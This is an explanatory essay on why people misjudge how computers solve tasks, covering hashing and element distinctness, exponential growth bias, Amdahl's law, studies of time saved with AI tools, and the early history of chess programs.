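# Why people find it hard to reason about how computers solve tasks far faster than they can

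## What is hard to picture about the way a computer solves a task?

Computers solve many tasks by methods that no person would use, either because the method would take a person centuries or because nobody had thought of it. People can rarely watch the steps a computer takes, so when they have to predict what it will do, they tend to imagine it doing the task their own way, only much faster. This makes some tasks look hopeless when a machine can finish them in a moment, and others look easy when machines do them badly. Computer scientists have complained about this habit since at least the 1980s, and researchers have more recently begun to run experiments on how people predict what AI systems will do.

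### A million files

Suppose a disk holds a million files and its owner wants to know which are copies of one another. The obvious way is to compare every file with every other. A list of n files contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for a million files comes to just under 500 billion. A person who compared one pair a second, without sleep, would need about 16,000 years, while a machine that compared a billion pairs a second would need a little over eight minutes.

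A sensible program for this job doesn't go through the pairs, so the eight-minute figure doesn't measure what the machine can do. The program reads each file once and computes a short code from its contents, using a rule that always gives the same code for the same contents (programmers call this a hash function). The code serves as an address in a large table. If the slot at that address is empty, the program records the file there. If the slot already holds a file, the program compares the two, because different files occasionally land in the same slot. On a disk with few copies and a large enough table, most files are never compared with another, and the whole job takes about a million lookups.

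A person can find copies by comparing pairs by eye. A computer can compare the same pairs at a billion a second, or it can use a different method, the table of codes. People who picture a machine at work tend to leave out the different method. With a million things to check, a sensible person wouldn't compare pairs either, but would sort them first so that copies end up side by side. Sorting is another method, between comparing pairs and using the table.

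| Method | Steps for a million files | At one step a second | At a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | about 500 billion | about 16,000 years | about 8 minutes |
| Sort, then compare neighbours | about 20 million | about 230 days | 0.02 seconds |
| Compute a code, look it up in a table | about 1 million | about 12 days | 0.001 seconds |

The steps don't all take the same amount of time. Computing a code means reading a whole file, while a comparison can stop at the first difference, and in practice the program spends nearly all its time fetching files from the disk. Practical programs therefore check file sizes first, since files of different lengths cannot be copies, and compute codes only for files that share a size with another. These details do not close the gap between the rows. A clerk who already had the codes could, working at human speed, finish in twelve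 days a job that would otherwise take longer than all of recorded history.

The method saves work through what it does to each file. *Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection* (2026), by van der Hoog, Rotenberg and Rutschmann, gives the known limits on how much work the problem takes, depending on which operations a program may use. If a comparison reveals only "same" or "different", no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case than checking all pairs, because any pair the program skipped might have been the only match. If a comparison also reveals which of two items comes first in some order, the program can sort the files, and the number of comparisons falls to roughly twenty per file. Michael Fredman proved in 1976 that no method confined to such comparisons can improve on that rate in the worst case. With codes, the expected work is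 proportional to the number of files. In *Hash Tables*, their Princeton lecture slides, Sedgewick and Wayne write that it is possible to beat the best comparison methods, "but only with different access to the symbol table keys", where the keys are the items being looked up. Someone who imagines looking at two files and judging whether they match is imagining the operation that requires 500 billion comparisons, however fast each one is.

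The table takes up memory. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Truly Low-Space Element Distinctness and Subset Sum via Pseudorandom Hash Functions*, call checking all pairs "the obvious algorithm" and point out that it needs almost no working memory beyond a note of the current place in the list. Sorting in near-linear time needs working memory that grows with the list. In the 1980s, computer scientists showed that this trade of time against memory is close to the best possible for methods that only compare items. In 2013, Beame, Clifford and Machmouchi found a way around this limit, using a method whose steps are very different from anything a person would do at a desk.

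Their program starts at a randomly chosen file. A scrambling rule turns the contents of that file into the number of another file on the list, and the program goes there and repeats the process. Two identical files lead to the same next file, so a trail that runs through both of them closes into a loop, which a program can detect while remembering only a couple of positions. Many loops form because two different files happen to produce the same number, and the program discards those. Leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors, a trail through a million files visits about a thousand of them before it repeats itself, and it has about one chance in a million of passing through both members of a matching pair. The program therefore tries about a million trails, each under a new rule. This takes about a billion steps, far fewer than the 500 billion needed to compare every pair, and uses very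 little memory. The original version assumed that the program could reread a store of random numbers that didn't count as memory. Chen and colleagues removed that assumption by using slightly more working space.

### A billion steps

A computer can do a billion simple steps, such as comparing two numbers, in about a second. A person doing one step a second would need about 32 years. The one-second figure is approximate, since an ordinary processor goes through a few billion cycles each second and can often do several things in one cycle.

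Single components are faster still. A neuron takes about a millisecond to recover after firing, while a transistor can operate at 800 gigahertz, about 800 million times faster. These figures come from *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book arguing against building superhuman AI. The ratio doesn't compare thinking speeds, because a brain runs a vast number of slow neurons at once and no whole processor runs at 800 gigahertz. The page uses the numbers only to warn against assuming that one mechanism's limits apply to another, as someone who had seen only birds might conclude that anything that flies must flap its wings.

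In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that people cannot imagine numbers of this size and should stop trying. Half an hour of computing is about a billion times as long as a microsecond, whereas a supersonic jet is, by his estimate, only a thousand times faster than a crawling baby. He complained that people who believe all change is gradual see the computer as a familiar cash register, "only somewhat bigger, faster, and more flexible".

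The lecture is a polemic that offers anecdotes where a psychologist would want measurements, and it is arguably too gloomy about scale. People can get from 16,000 years to eight minutes by dividing by a billion, without having to picture a billion of anything. But division won't get them from comparing pairs to using a table of codes, let alone to following a random trail that closes on itself, because they have to think of a different method or hear of it.

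Dijkstra made a similar point in a quarrel with the mathematician Herbert Robbins. Robbins had argued that no great leap in mathematical ability was possible, because the brain is limited in the same way as a runner, who will never run 100 metres in five seconds however much is spent on training. Dijkstra replied that a person who wants to get from A to B quickly now has alternatives to running. Robbins was probably right about runners, but on Dijkstra's account he was wrong to assume that people can travel only as fast as they can run.

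People who know some programming still have this trouble, though in a different form. Gal-Ezer and Zur (2003), in *The efficiency of algorithms*, gave Israeli high-school pupils two programs that multiply whole numbers by repeated addition. The shorter program adds up copies of the second number, one for each unit of the first, so 1,000,000 × 3 takes a million additions. The longer one first checks which number is smaller and needs only three. Before their lessons on efficiency, 19% of the tenth-graders correctly picked the longer program as more efficient. Three quarters picked the shorter, and 55% gave its shortness as the reason. Among eleventh-graders who had finished the course, 56% answered correctly. On another question, only 5 to 10.5% of pupils said that two programs must be equally efficient because they do the same task. Pupils mostly knew, then, that methods can differ in efficiency,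 but they judged efficiency by how the program looked on the page.

University students with more experience made the opposite mistake. Krishnamurthi, Bahl and colleagues (2022), in *Problematic and Persistent Post-Secondary Program Performance Preconceptions*, showed students at a selective American university sets of programs that gave the same results in effectively the same time, and asked which were more efficient. In the 2020 round, with 172 students, at most 29% of the answers for any pair were "equal" and at most 20% were "I don't know". Many students assumed that the machine carries out the text as written, but a compiler, the program that translates the text into machine instructions, may rearrange the work considerably. In the 2021 round, the researchers showed students a list of 18 such rearrangements. 80% of the students knew none of them, yet the students' confidence in their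 rankings seems to have gone up. The researchers deliberately used a language that few of the students already knew, so the result may overstate how badly people judge programs in a language they use daily. Neither study asked anyone to picture doing the task by hand, but both show that people can misjudge the work a program causes even when they can see the program.

### Algorithms, search trees and neural networks

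Knuth (1977), in *Algorithms*, an article for *Scientific American*, defines an algorithm as a set of rules for getting a specific output from a specific input, with every step precise enough to translate into computer language. "Read both files from the start, stop at the first difference, and report a match if both end together without one" comes close to an algorithm, while "See which files match" is only a request. Two algorithms can give the same output for every input but share almost no steps.

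Many tasks require a series of choices. All the possible sequences of choices from a starting position form a branching structure called a search tree. In noughts and crosses, the first player can choose from nine squares, the opponent from the remaining eight, and so on, so two players could fill the board in 362,880 different orders if they ignored winning lines. Each order is one path through the tree. The routes a delivery van could take and the ways to build a timetable also form search trees.

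The branching factor of a tree is the average number of choices at each point, about 35 in chess and about 250 in the board game Go. Each further move multiplies the number of possible sequences by roughly that amount, so there are about 1,200 sequences of two moves in chess and more than 60,000 in Go. After a few more moves, the complete tree is too large for any machine to search.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody writes by hand. The network turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into numbers, multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and passes the results through more layers of the same kind until the last one produces an output. The weights usually start out random. During training, another program compares the output with the desired one, works out which small change to each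 weight would have brought the two closer, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are large networks of this sort. Anyone who can read the duplicate-finding program can learn its method from the code. A programmer who trains a network writes the training procedure, but that code doesn't describe the steps the finished network will take to answer a given question.

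### Four different predictions

The question "What will the machine do?" can mean at least four things: whether it can do the task, what method it will use, what mistakes it will make, and what it will output. A person can be right about one and wrong about another.

The disk owner who calculates eight minutes correctly concludes that a machine can find the duplicates, but has the wrong method in mind. The error does no harm with a million files. With a billion files, comparing every pair at a billion pairs a second would take about 16 years, so the owner would wrongly conclude that the job is infeasible. Using the table takes only a billion lookups, which add about a second to the time spent reading the files.

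Even someone who knows the method perfectly has to think separately about its mistakes. A program that relied on its codes and skipped the final comparison would, very rarely, declare two unrelated files identical. A tired clerk overlooks copies but would hardly mistake a tax return for a holiday photograph. In practice, the program's failure to recognize near-copies matters more. If someone brightens a single pixel of a photograph and saves it again, the new file will almost certainly get an entirely different code, and the program will treat the two files as different, though any person would call them the same picture. Dijkstra regarded this sensitivity to small changes as a radical novelty in its own right, because people grow up with devices in which a slightly harder push has a slightly greater effect, whereas changing one bit in a digital system can alter everything.

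The output can be the easiest of the four to foresee. Comparing pairs, sorting, and looking up codes with a final check all produce the same list of duplicates, so the owner doesn't need to know which method was used to be sure that files listed as duplicates of each other are identical in every byte. But before the program runs, the owner can't tell which files it will list, even with full knowledge of the algorithm.

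## How much does a great gain in speed buy?

A machine that can compare every pair among a million files in eight minutes would need sixteen years for a billion files, because a thousand times as many files make a million times as many pairs. The benefit of speed therefore depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. With some methods, a fast machine can solve problems a billion times larger than a person could, but with others it can solve only slightly larger ones.

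### A day of computing

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a machine that takes a billion steps a second takes about 8.6 × 10¹³ steps in a day. The largest problem it can finish in a day is the largest size, n, that requires no more than that many steps.

Long multiplication pairs each digit of one number with each digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² small multiplications. The square root of 8.6 × 10¹³ is about 9.3 million, so in a day the machine could multiply two numbers with more than nine million digits each.

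Suppose someone has n weights and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly one kilogram. The simplest method is to try every combination. Each weight is either on the scale or off it, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each additional weight doubles the number. If checking a combination takes one step, the machine can check every combination of 46 weights in a day. With a 47th weight, it would run well into the next day.

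A machine a thousand times faster can multiply numbers about 32 times longer in the same time, because 32 is roughly the square root of a thousand. The number of weights it can handle rises only from 46 to 56. Each added weight doubles the work, so ten more multiply it by 1,024 and use up the whole gain.

| Steps for size n | Example | Largest n in a day: a person, one step a second | A machine, a billion steps a second | A machine a thousand times faster |
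|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Look up each item once | 86,400 | 86 trillion | 86,000 trillion |
| n × log₂ n | Sort a list | 6,800 | 2 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| n² | Long multiplication | 290 | 9.3 million | 290 million |
| n³ | Multiply two square grids of numbers, n by n | 44 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| 2ⁿ | Try every combination of n weights | 16 | 46 | 56 |
| n! | Try every order of n delivery stops | 8 | 16 | 18 |

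The last row uses the factorial, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which counts the orders in which a van could visit n places. In a day, a person who wrote out one order a second without rest could find the best route for eight stops, and a machine a billion times faster could find it for sixteen. Search trees grow in much the same way. A chess program that examined every branch would search only about two ply (moves by one player) deeper on a machine a thousand times faster.

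Each row describes a method, so a task can move to a different row when someone finds a better one. In 1974, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a better method for the weights. Their program splits 80 weights into two heaps of 40 and lists the total of every combination within each heap, about 1.1 trillion totals per heap. It sorts both lists, then works through one from the bottom and the other from the top, looking for two totals that add up to a kilogram. Sorting is most of the work and takes about 9 × 10¹³ comparisons, or roughly a day on the original machine. The new method adds 34 weights to the original 46, while the thousandfold faster machine added ten. It needs enough memory to hold two trillion totals, which is expensive.

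The limit for delivery routes moved much further. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in the layout of a microchip and proved that no shorter one existed. Their programs used more than a century of processor time, spread over many machines, but they checked only a tiny fraction of the possible orders because they could prove that whole regions of the search tree contained nothing better. Another layout of the same size might be harder to solve. Still, anyone who had concluded from the number of possible orders that no machine could find the best route would have been wrong.

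For some tasks, nobody knows a method much better than trying every possibility. A good modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and the best published attacks on such ciphers are only slightly better than trying them all. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take about 10²² years, and a machine a thousand times faster would still take about 10¹⁹ years. The faster machine makes no practical difference here, though a person impressed by the speed of computers might expect it to.

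### How people judge growth

A quantity grows exponentially when each step multiplies it by the same factor. The number of combinations grows this way because each extra weight doubles it. Psychologists have studied how people predict exponential growth since the 1970s. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an index that rose exponentially over several years and asked them to estimate its value in the tenth year by intuition. Ninety per cent gave an answer less than half the correct one.

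Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar gave an example of such a series in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the series reaches 22,026 in 1980. They reported that people in the 1975 experiment extended the series by multiplying, but by too small a factor. If the true yearly factor is eᵇ, most people's answers fitted a factor of about e^(0.2b), apart from a constant that varied from person to person. In the example, b is 1, so they would multiply by about 1.22 each year and get about 400 for 1980. When people saw a graph instead of numbers, the 0.2 fell to 0.04, so they would have extended the same series at about 4% a year.

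Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and presented it as a case of experienced researchers themselves underestimating exponential dynamics. His criticism gives good reason to distrust the study's exact figures, and perhaps the model fitted to them. But the general finding has other support, much of it from the coronavirus pandemic.

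In an experiment for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their curve was much straighter than the real one, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 figures, and their estimates also fell well short, although the pandemic had made exponential growth a topic of daily news. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on both straight and exponential trends. The participants extended the straight trends precisely and with little bias, so their difficulty with exponential curves can't come from a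 general inability to continue a line.

The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, but they still showed it. They did especially badly at estimating how much slower growth would achieve. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gives figures for this mistake. Participants estimated the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number that slowing the growth would prevent. The third answer should equal the difference between the first two, but 66% or 76% of the people in the comparison, depending on the wording, gave a smaller number. A better computing method often helps by slowing the rate at which the work grows, so if the same holds for computing, people will undervalue the better method even more than they underestimate the work that the old one takes. Nobody in these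 experiments answered questions about computers, so this is only a guess.

More data about the series doesn't seem to help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. A calculator helps with the arithmetic, but *Misperception of Exponential Growth* notes that it doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the growth itself. Participants in that experiment earned money for accuracy and strongly overestimated how accurate they had been.

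Some ways of presenting growth make it easier to estimate. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht falling series instead of rising ones, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches about 3 after five more years. The best quarter of those who predicted the later value got it about right, and the median participant used between 54% and 65% of the true exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series. The weakest quarter hardly improved. Part of the gain probably arises because a falling series can't drop below zero, which leaves little room for large errors. Timmers and Wagenaar found a smaller gain with graphs. They showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the page at the same moment, one steepening and the other levelling off. In 67% of their answers, students said the levelling curve would get there first.

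*Intuition and exponential growth* found that stating the growth as a doubling time, such as "doubles every three days", reduced people's errors. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, brought some estimates close to the right answer. *Is my visualization better than yours?* included a short lesson. Before the lesson, people with more mathematical education did no better than the others, but they learned more from it.

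Both kinds of rewording carry over easily to computing. "Each extra weight doubles the work" is a doubling time, with weights in place of days. Asking how large a problem a computer can solve in a day reverses the question, so the answer is a modest number like 46 rather than an unimaginable one like 7 × 10¹³.

### A million and a billion

People also have trouble with large numbers that aren't growing. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark numbers on a line running from a thousand to a billion. If the line were a metre long, a million would belong one millimetre from the left end. About half the participants placed the numbers roughly where they belonged. Nearly all the others put a million close to the middle and spaced the other numbers evenly within each half. They seem to have treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal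 steps in a list of words.

Someone who does this will find a machine that takes a billion steps a second only about twice as impressive as one that takes a million, and will expect a job of a billion steps to be only about twice as large as a job of a million. The first error leads them to expect too little of the machine and the second too much, so knowing that people misjudge large numbers doesn't tell us which they will do. Half of the participants didn't make the mistake, which counts against Dijkstra's view that such numbers are beyond human imagination.

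Skill at estimating large numbers wouldn't have helped the Israeli pupils who judged a program's efficiency by its length, because they first needed to ask how the number of steps depends on the input.

### When the machine does half the job

So far the machine has done all of the work. In most jobs it does a part, and people or slower equipment do the rest. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the benefit of speed, and engineers now express his argument as a formula:

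overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part the machine speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original job takes one unit of time, the rest of the job still takes 1 − p, and the faster part shrinks from p to p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the formula.

Suppose a tax adviser spends eight hours on a client's return, four on calculations and four in conversation with the client. Software that does the calculations ten times faster cuts the job to four hours and 24 minutes, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Software that does them a thousand times faster cuts it to four hours and about 14 seconds. Making that software another million times faster would save at most those 14 seconds. Faster calculations can never make this job more than twice as fast. If calculations had taken 90% of the original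 time, the limit would have been ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times.

The same thing happens inside a computer. If the program that looks for duplicate files spends 95% of its time fetching them from the disk, an infinitely fast processor would cut its running time by only about 5%.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same, but John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a faster machine usually give it a larger problem. He and his colleagues had achieved speedups of more than a thousandfold on a computer with 1,024 processors by enlarging the problems along with the machine, which reduced the proportion of the work that couldn't be shared out. Likewise, the tax adviser might compare hundreds of ways of arranging the client's affairs in the same four hours and 14 seconds, which would make the service better but no quicker.

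New tools can also add work, because someone has to tell the machine what to do and read the result. If this takes a share v of the original time, the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + v). The job gets slower whenever v is larger than the share of time the machine saves. For example, most people can add 27 and 56 in the time it takes to type the sum into a chat window.

### Forecasts of the time that AI saves

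To forecast how much time an AI system will save them, people have to estimate the whole job, including any work that the system leaves to them or adds. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared such forecasts with measured times for 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, explaining how to boil an egg or summarizing an article. One sample of 401 American adults predicted how long the tasks would take, and a separate sample of 836 people did them, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

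The forecasters expected the chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task on average and to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks. It produced a statistically significant saving on three: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarizing a long article and editing a long text. People predicted their unaided times well, with an average error of under three seconds, which could easily be chance. With the chatbot, the tasks took almost a minute longer than forecast. About 68 people did each task in each condition, so the experiment could have missed small savings on single tasks. When Yu and colleagues pooled the harder tasks, they found an average saving of 26 seconds with the chatbot, but they found no difference on the easy ones.

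The chatbot took an average of 2.9 seconds to respond. People spent the rest of the time writing their requests and dealing with the answers, so an instant reply would have saved them less than three seconds. On one logic puzzle, forecasters expected to save more than two minutes, but the people who used the chatbot took nearly two minutes longer than those who didn't. The chatbot tended to give long answers full of logical notation, which people had to work through.

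The forecasters may have pictured the 2.9 seconds and forgotten the rest, but the researchers didn't test this. They suggest that people may confuse saving effort with saving time, since participants who used the chatbot reported less mental effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They also suggest that people may not vividly picture what working with a chatbot involves. The forecasters had lower hopes for human help, expecting a highly intelligent helper to save them only 17 seconds.

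The same group found a similar result in three further experiments, with 2,691 participants and a somewhat different set of tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a predicted saving of 55.7 seconds and a measured saving of 7.5 seconds, which may be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, people were ten seconds slower with the chatbot (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). Writing the request took longer than dealing with the answer, even though participants copied 41% of their requests straight from the instructions.

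Practice didn't correct the error, at least in the short run. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone, then gave everyone two easy tasks and let them choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had just used it chose it again for 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. But two tasks in one sitting is little practice, and some participants may have carried on with whatever they had just been doing.

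All of these tasks take an unaided person less than five minutes, so the fixed time needed to write a request makes a large difference, and the results can't show whether people misjudge the saving on a job of several hours. The participants were online survey workers with no strong reason to hurry. The timing comparisons used different but overlapping samples for the forecasts and the tasks, so they describe averages and can't show how far off any one person's forecast was. A newer model, or a program that acts on a document without a chat request, might well save more time.

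The best-known evidence on longer work by experts is a trial by the research organization METR, reported in *Measuring the impact of early-2025 AI on experienced open-source developer productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025). Sixteen software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools for. The developers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time writing requests, waiting and checking the results.

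The developers had done the tasks themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. But these 16 people, with years of experience in large, mature projects, were an unusual group. They had less to gain from AI than newcomers would, and high standards for what they would accept. The trial also measured tools from early 2025, which later ones soon surpassed.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many developers were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was missing tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its figures were poor evidence of how much.

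## Why did winning chess programs not play the way people expected?

Chess is the best-documented case of people wrongly predicting how a machine would do a task. The record starts in 1836, more than a century before a computer played a full game, and it includes mistakes by people who knew a lot about computers.

### Poe's two arguments

In the 1830s, the showman Johann Maelzel toured the United States with the Turk, a life-sized figure that sat behind a cabinet and played chess against audience members. Wolfgang von Kempelen had built it in the previous century, with room inside the cabinet for a strong player to hide. The writer Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and concluded correctly that a person was operating it. He noticed, for example, that the Turk rolled its eyes only when its next move was obvious, and suggested that in harder positions the hidden player was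 too busy to work the eyes. But he also made two general arguments about machines, and both fail.

In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that wheels can carry out a calculation because the data determine the first step and each step determines the next. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and different spectators would advise different moves. Even if the machine's own moves followed a fixed sequence, the opponent's free choices would disrupt it. Poe concluded that only a mind could be choosing the moves.

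His premise holds for the rules of chess, which usually allow a player many legal moves, but not for a player who chooses by a fixed rule. A player who always listed the legal moves in a standard order and played the first would play terribly, but the rule would pick exactly one move in every position. The opponent's freedom doesn't change this, because the rule covers any position the opponent produces. In 1914 the Spanish inventor Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, whatever the defence.

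History of Information, a website on the history of media and computing, connects Poe's comparison with what programmers later called conditional branching, in which the result of one operation determines the next. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), a magazine article by the mathematician Claude Shannon, gives the example of an instruction that makes the computer compare the numbers in two boxes of its memory and, depending on which is larger, either carry on or jump to another part of the program. With enough of these instructions, a program can respond differently to every move an opponent might make. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)*, an encyclopedia entry on Poe's essay, credits him with noticing that chess is hard for a computer because the number of possible games explodes, but calls his argument "still entirely wrong".

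Poe's second argument, in the original printing in the Southern Literary Messenger, starts from the fact that the Turk sometimes lost. He argued that once an inventor knows how to make a machine play chess, extending the same principle will make it win a game, and extending it further will make it win every game. Since no inventor would stop before that point, a real machine would always win, so Poe concluded that the Turk couldn't be a machine.

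Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, replied that Poe was treating a machine that always wins as no harder to design than one that wins occasionally. Poe had a point in principle, since a program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly. But that would take far more work than winning occasionally. Even a perfect player might not win every game, because chess may well be a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

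Anyone who accepted both arguments would expect a chess machine to be either impossible or unbeatable. The first real chess programs simply played badly.

### What Shannon asked the computer to do

Shannon, who worked at Bell Laboratories, estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. A game of 40 moves a side then has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. He wrote that a machine checking one sequence every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Tsan-sheng Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that current hardware could be about 10⁸ times faster than Shannon's imagined machine, which would still leave about 10⁹⁸ years.

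A dictionary that gave the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries, so Shannon ruled that out too. He settled for a program that would play roughly as well as a good human player. Such a program has to stop looking ahead long before the game ends and judge the position it has reached.

For this he proposed an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In a more compact notation than his, his example is:

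score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for badly placed pawns and m for legal moves. If White is a rook ahead but has two more badly placed pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 1 − 1, or 3. The value of 200 for a king makes losing it worse than losing everything else combined. Shannon called the smaller weights rough estimates and meant the formula only as an illustration.

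A program choosing a move has to consider the opponent's reply, not just the highest score the move could lead to. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. That score is +1 after the first of White's three moves, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first, even if one of the others could lead to a higher score than +1 against a careless opponent.

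The same procedure, called minimax, works at any depth. The program scores the positions at the end of the search tree and works backwards, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does. Chess players reason in much the same way over a few moves, so Shannon's basic method was not foreign to them. He disagreed with later programmers about how much of the tree to examine.

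### Why early programs copied the masters

Shannon used the term "type A" for a strategy that examines every line of play to the same depth. He expected this form of brute-force search to be slow and weak. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a program looking three moves ahead for each side (six ply) must score about a billion positions. At one position per microsecond, which Shannon considered very optimistic, it would need more than 16 minutes for a single move and about ten hours for its half of a 40-move game.

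It would also make foolish mistakes by stopping its search at the wrong moment. If the last move it examines is White's queen capturing Black's, White appears to be nine points ahead, although Black is about to take back. A program that doesn't search far enough to include the recapture may give up other things to reach this imaginary advantage.

Human masters examine far fewer positions than chess programs do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud while choosing a move. In one case that Shannon describes, a master considered 16 variations, up to nine ply deep, and 44 positions in all. De Groot also found that the best players didn't generally look much further ahead than good club players, but tended to notice the promising moves sooner.

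Shannon quotes the American chess master Reuben Fine, who complained that people think masters foresee nearly everything. Fine called this "pure fantasy" and advised players to note the main consequences two moves ahead and work out forced lines as they arise.

Shannon therefore recommended a "type B" strategy, with two changes. The program would follow captures, checks and threats until the position was quiet enough to score, always looking at least two moves ahead but never more than about ten. It would also use a second formula to decide which moves to examine, applying a stricter standard as it searched deeper. Shannon warned that this kind of selective search can discard the winning move, because some of the strongest moves in chess seem at first to lose a piece.

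He wrote that programmers shouldn't "design the strategy in our own image", since computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognizing things. He thought a computer should do more raw calculation than a person, but that being even a little selective about what it calculated would save a great deal of work. He also thought a program would be much more efficient if it recognized the standard patterns that masters know, provided somebody could describe those patterns exactly enough.

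Most early programmers followed his recommendation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, a 1950s program by Alex Bernstein searched four ply deep and considered seven moves at each ply, so it reached at most 2,401 final positions. A full search with 30 moves at each ply would reach 810,000. The Kotok-McCarthy program considered four moves at the first ply, then three, two and two, and only one after that. It followed at most 48 lines, not many more than the 16 that de Groot's master examined.

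### Alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's calculation had left out a method for skipping much of the search without any risk of missing the best move. In his example, suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and found that the move guarantees at least +1. The first reply it examines to White's second move gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse, so the second move can't be better than the first, and the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply it examines to White's third move gives −6, it can skip two more for the same reason. It then plays the same move as the full search after scoring five positions instead of nine.

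This is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score one side can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which the other side can limit it. Human players use the same logic when they reject a move after finding one good reply to it, but a computer can apply it throughout the tree without losing track.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at the −7 reply last, and the other two had scored above +1, it would have examined all three. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* gives the smallest possible number of final positions, for a tree with b choices at each turn and a depth of n ply, as

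b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding half of n up in the first term and down in the second. With 30 moves and four ply, this gives 30² + 30² − 1, or 1,799, compared with 810,000 for the full search. In the worst case, pruning saves nothing.

With ideal pruning, Shannon's six-ply search would score 53,999 positions. At a microsecond each, that would take about a twentieth of a second, whereas he had allowed more than 16 minutes. But the computers of the time were much slower. Bernstein's program took about eight minutes to search 2,401 lines, and at that pace 53,999 would have taken three hours. Selective search was therefore a sensible choice for an ordinary 1950s machine, even for someone who knew about pruning.

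A program can't know in advance which move is best to search first, but it can make good guesses. One way is to search to one ply, then start again and search to two, then three, using the results of each search to order the moves for the next. The repeated work adds little because each search is so much larger than the one before. Programs also store positions they have already examined in a table of codes, much like the one that finds duplicate files, so they needn't search a position again when a different order of moves leads to it. Later measurements in chess, draughts and Othello showed that programs with such improvements can get close to the ideal.

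Pruning also increases the benefit of a faster machine. A thousandfold gain in speed adds only about two ply to a full search, but about four to a pruned search under ideal conditions.

### The turn to brute force

Newell, Shaw and Simon used a weak form of pruning in a chess program in the late 1950s, but programmers took years to see how much pruning changed the case for selective search. A selective program can prune too, and it always examines fewer positions than a full search of the same depth. But full search had become practical, and it didn't discard good moves just because they looked bad at first.

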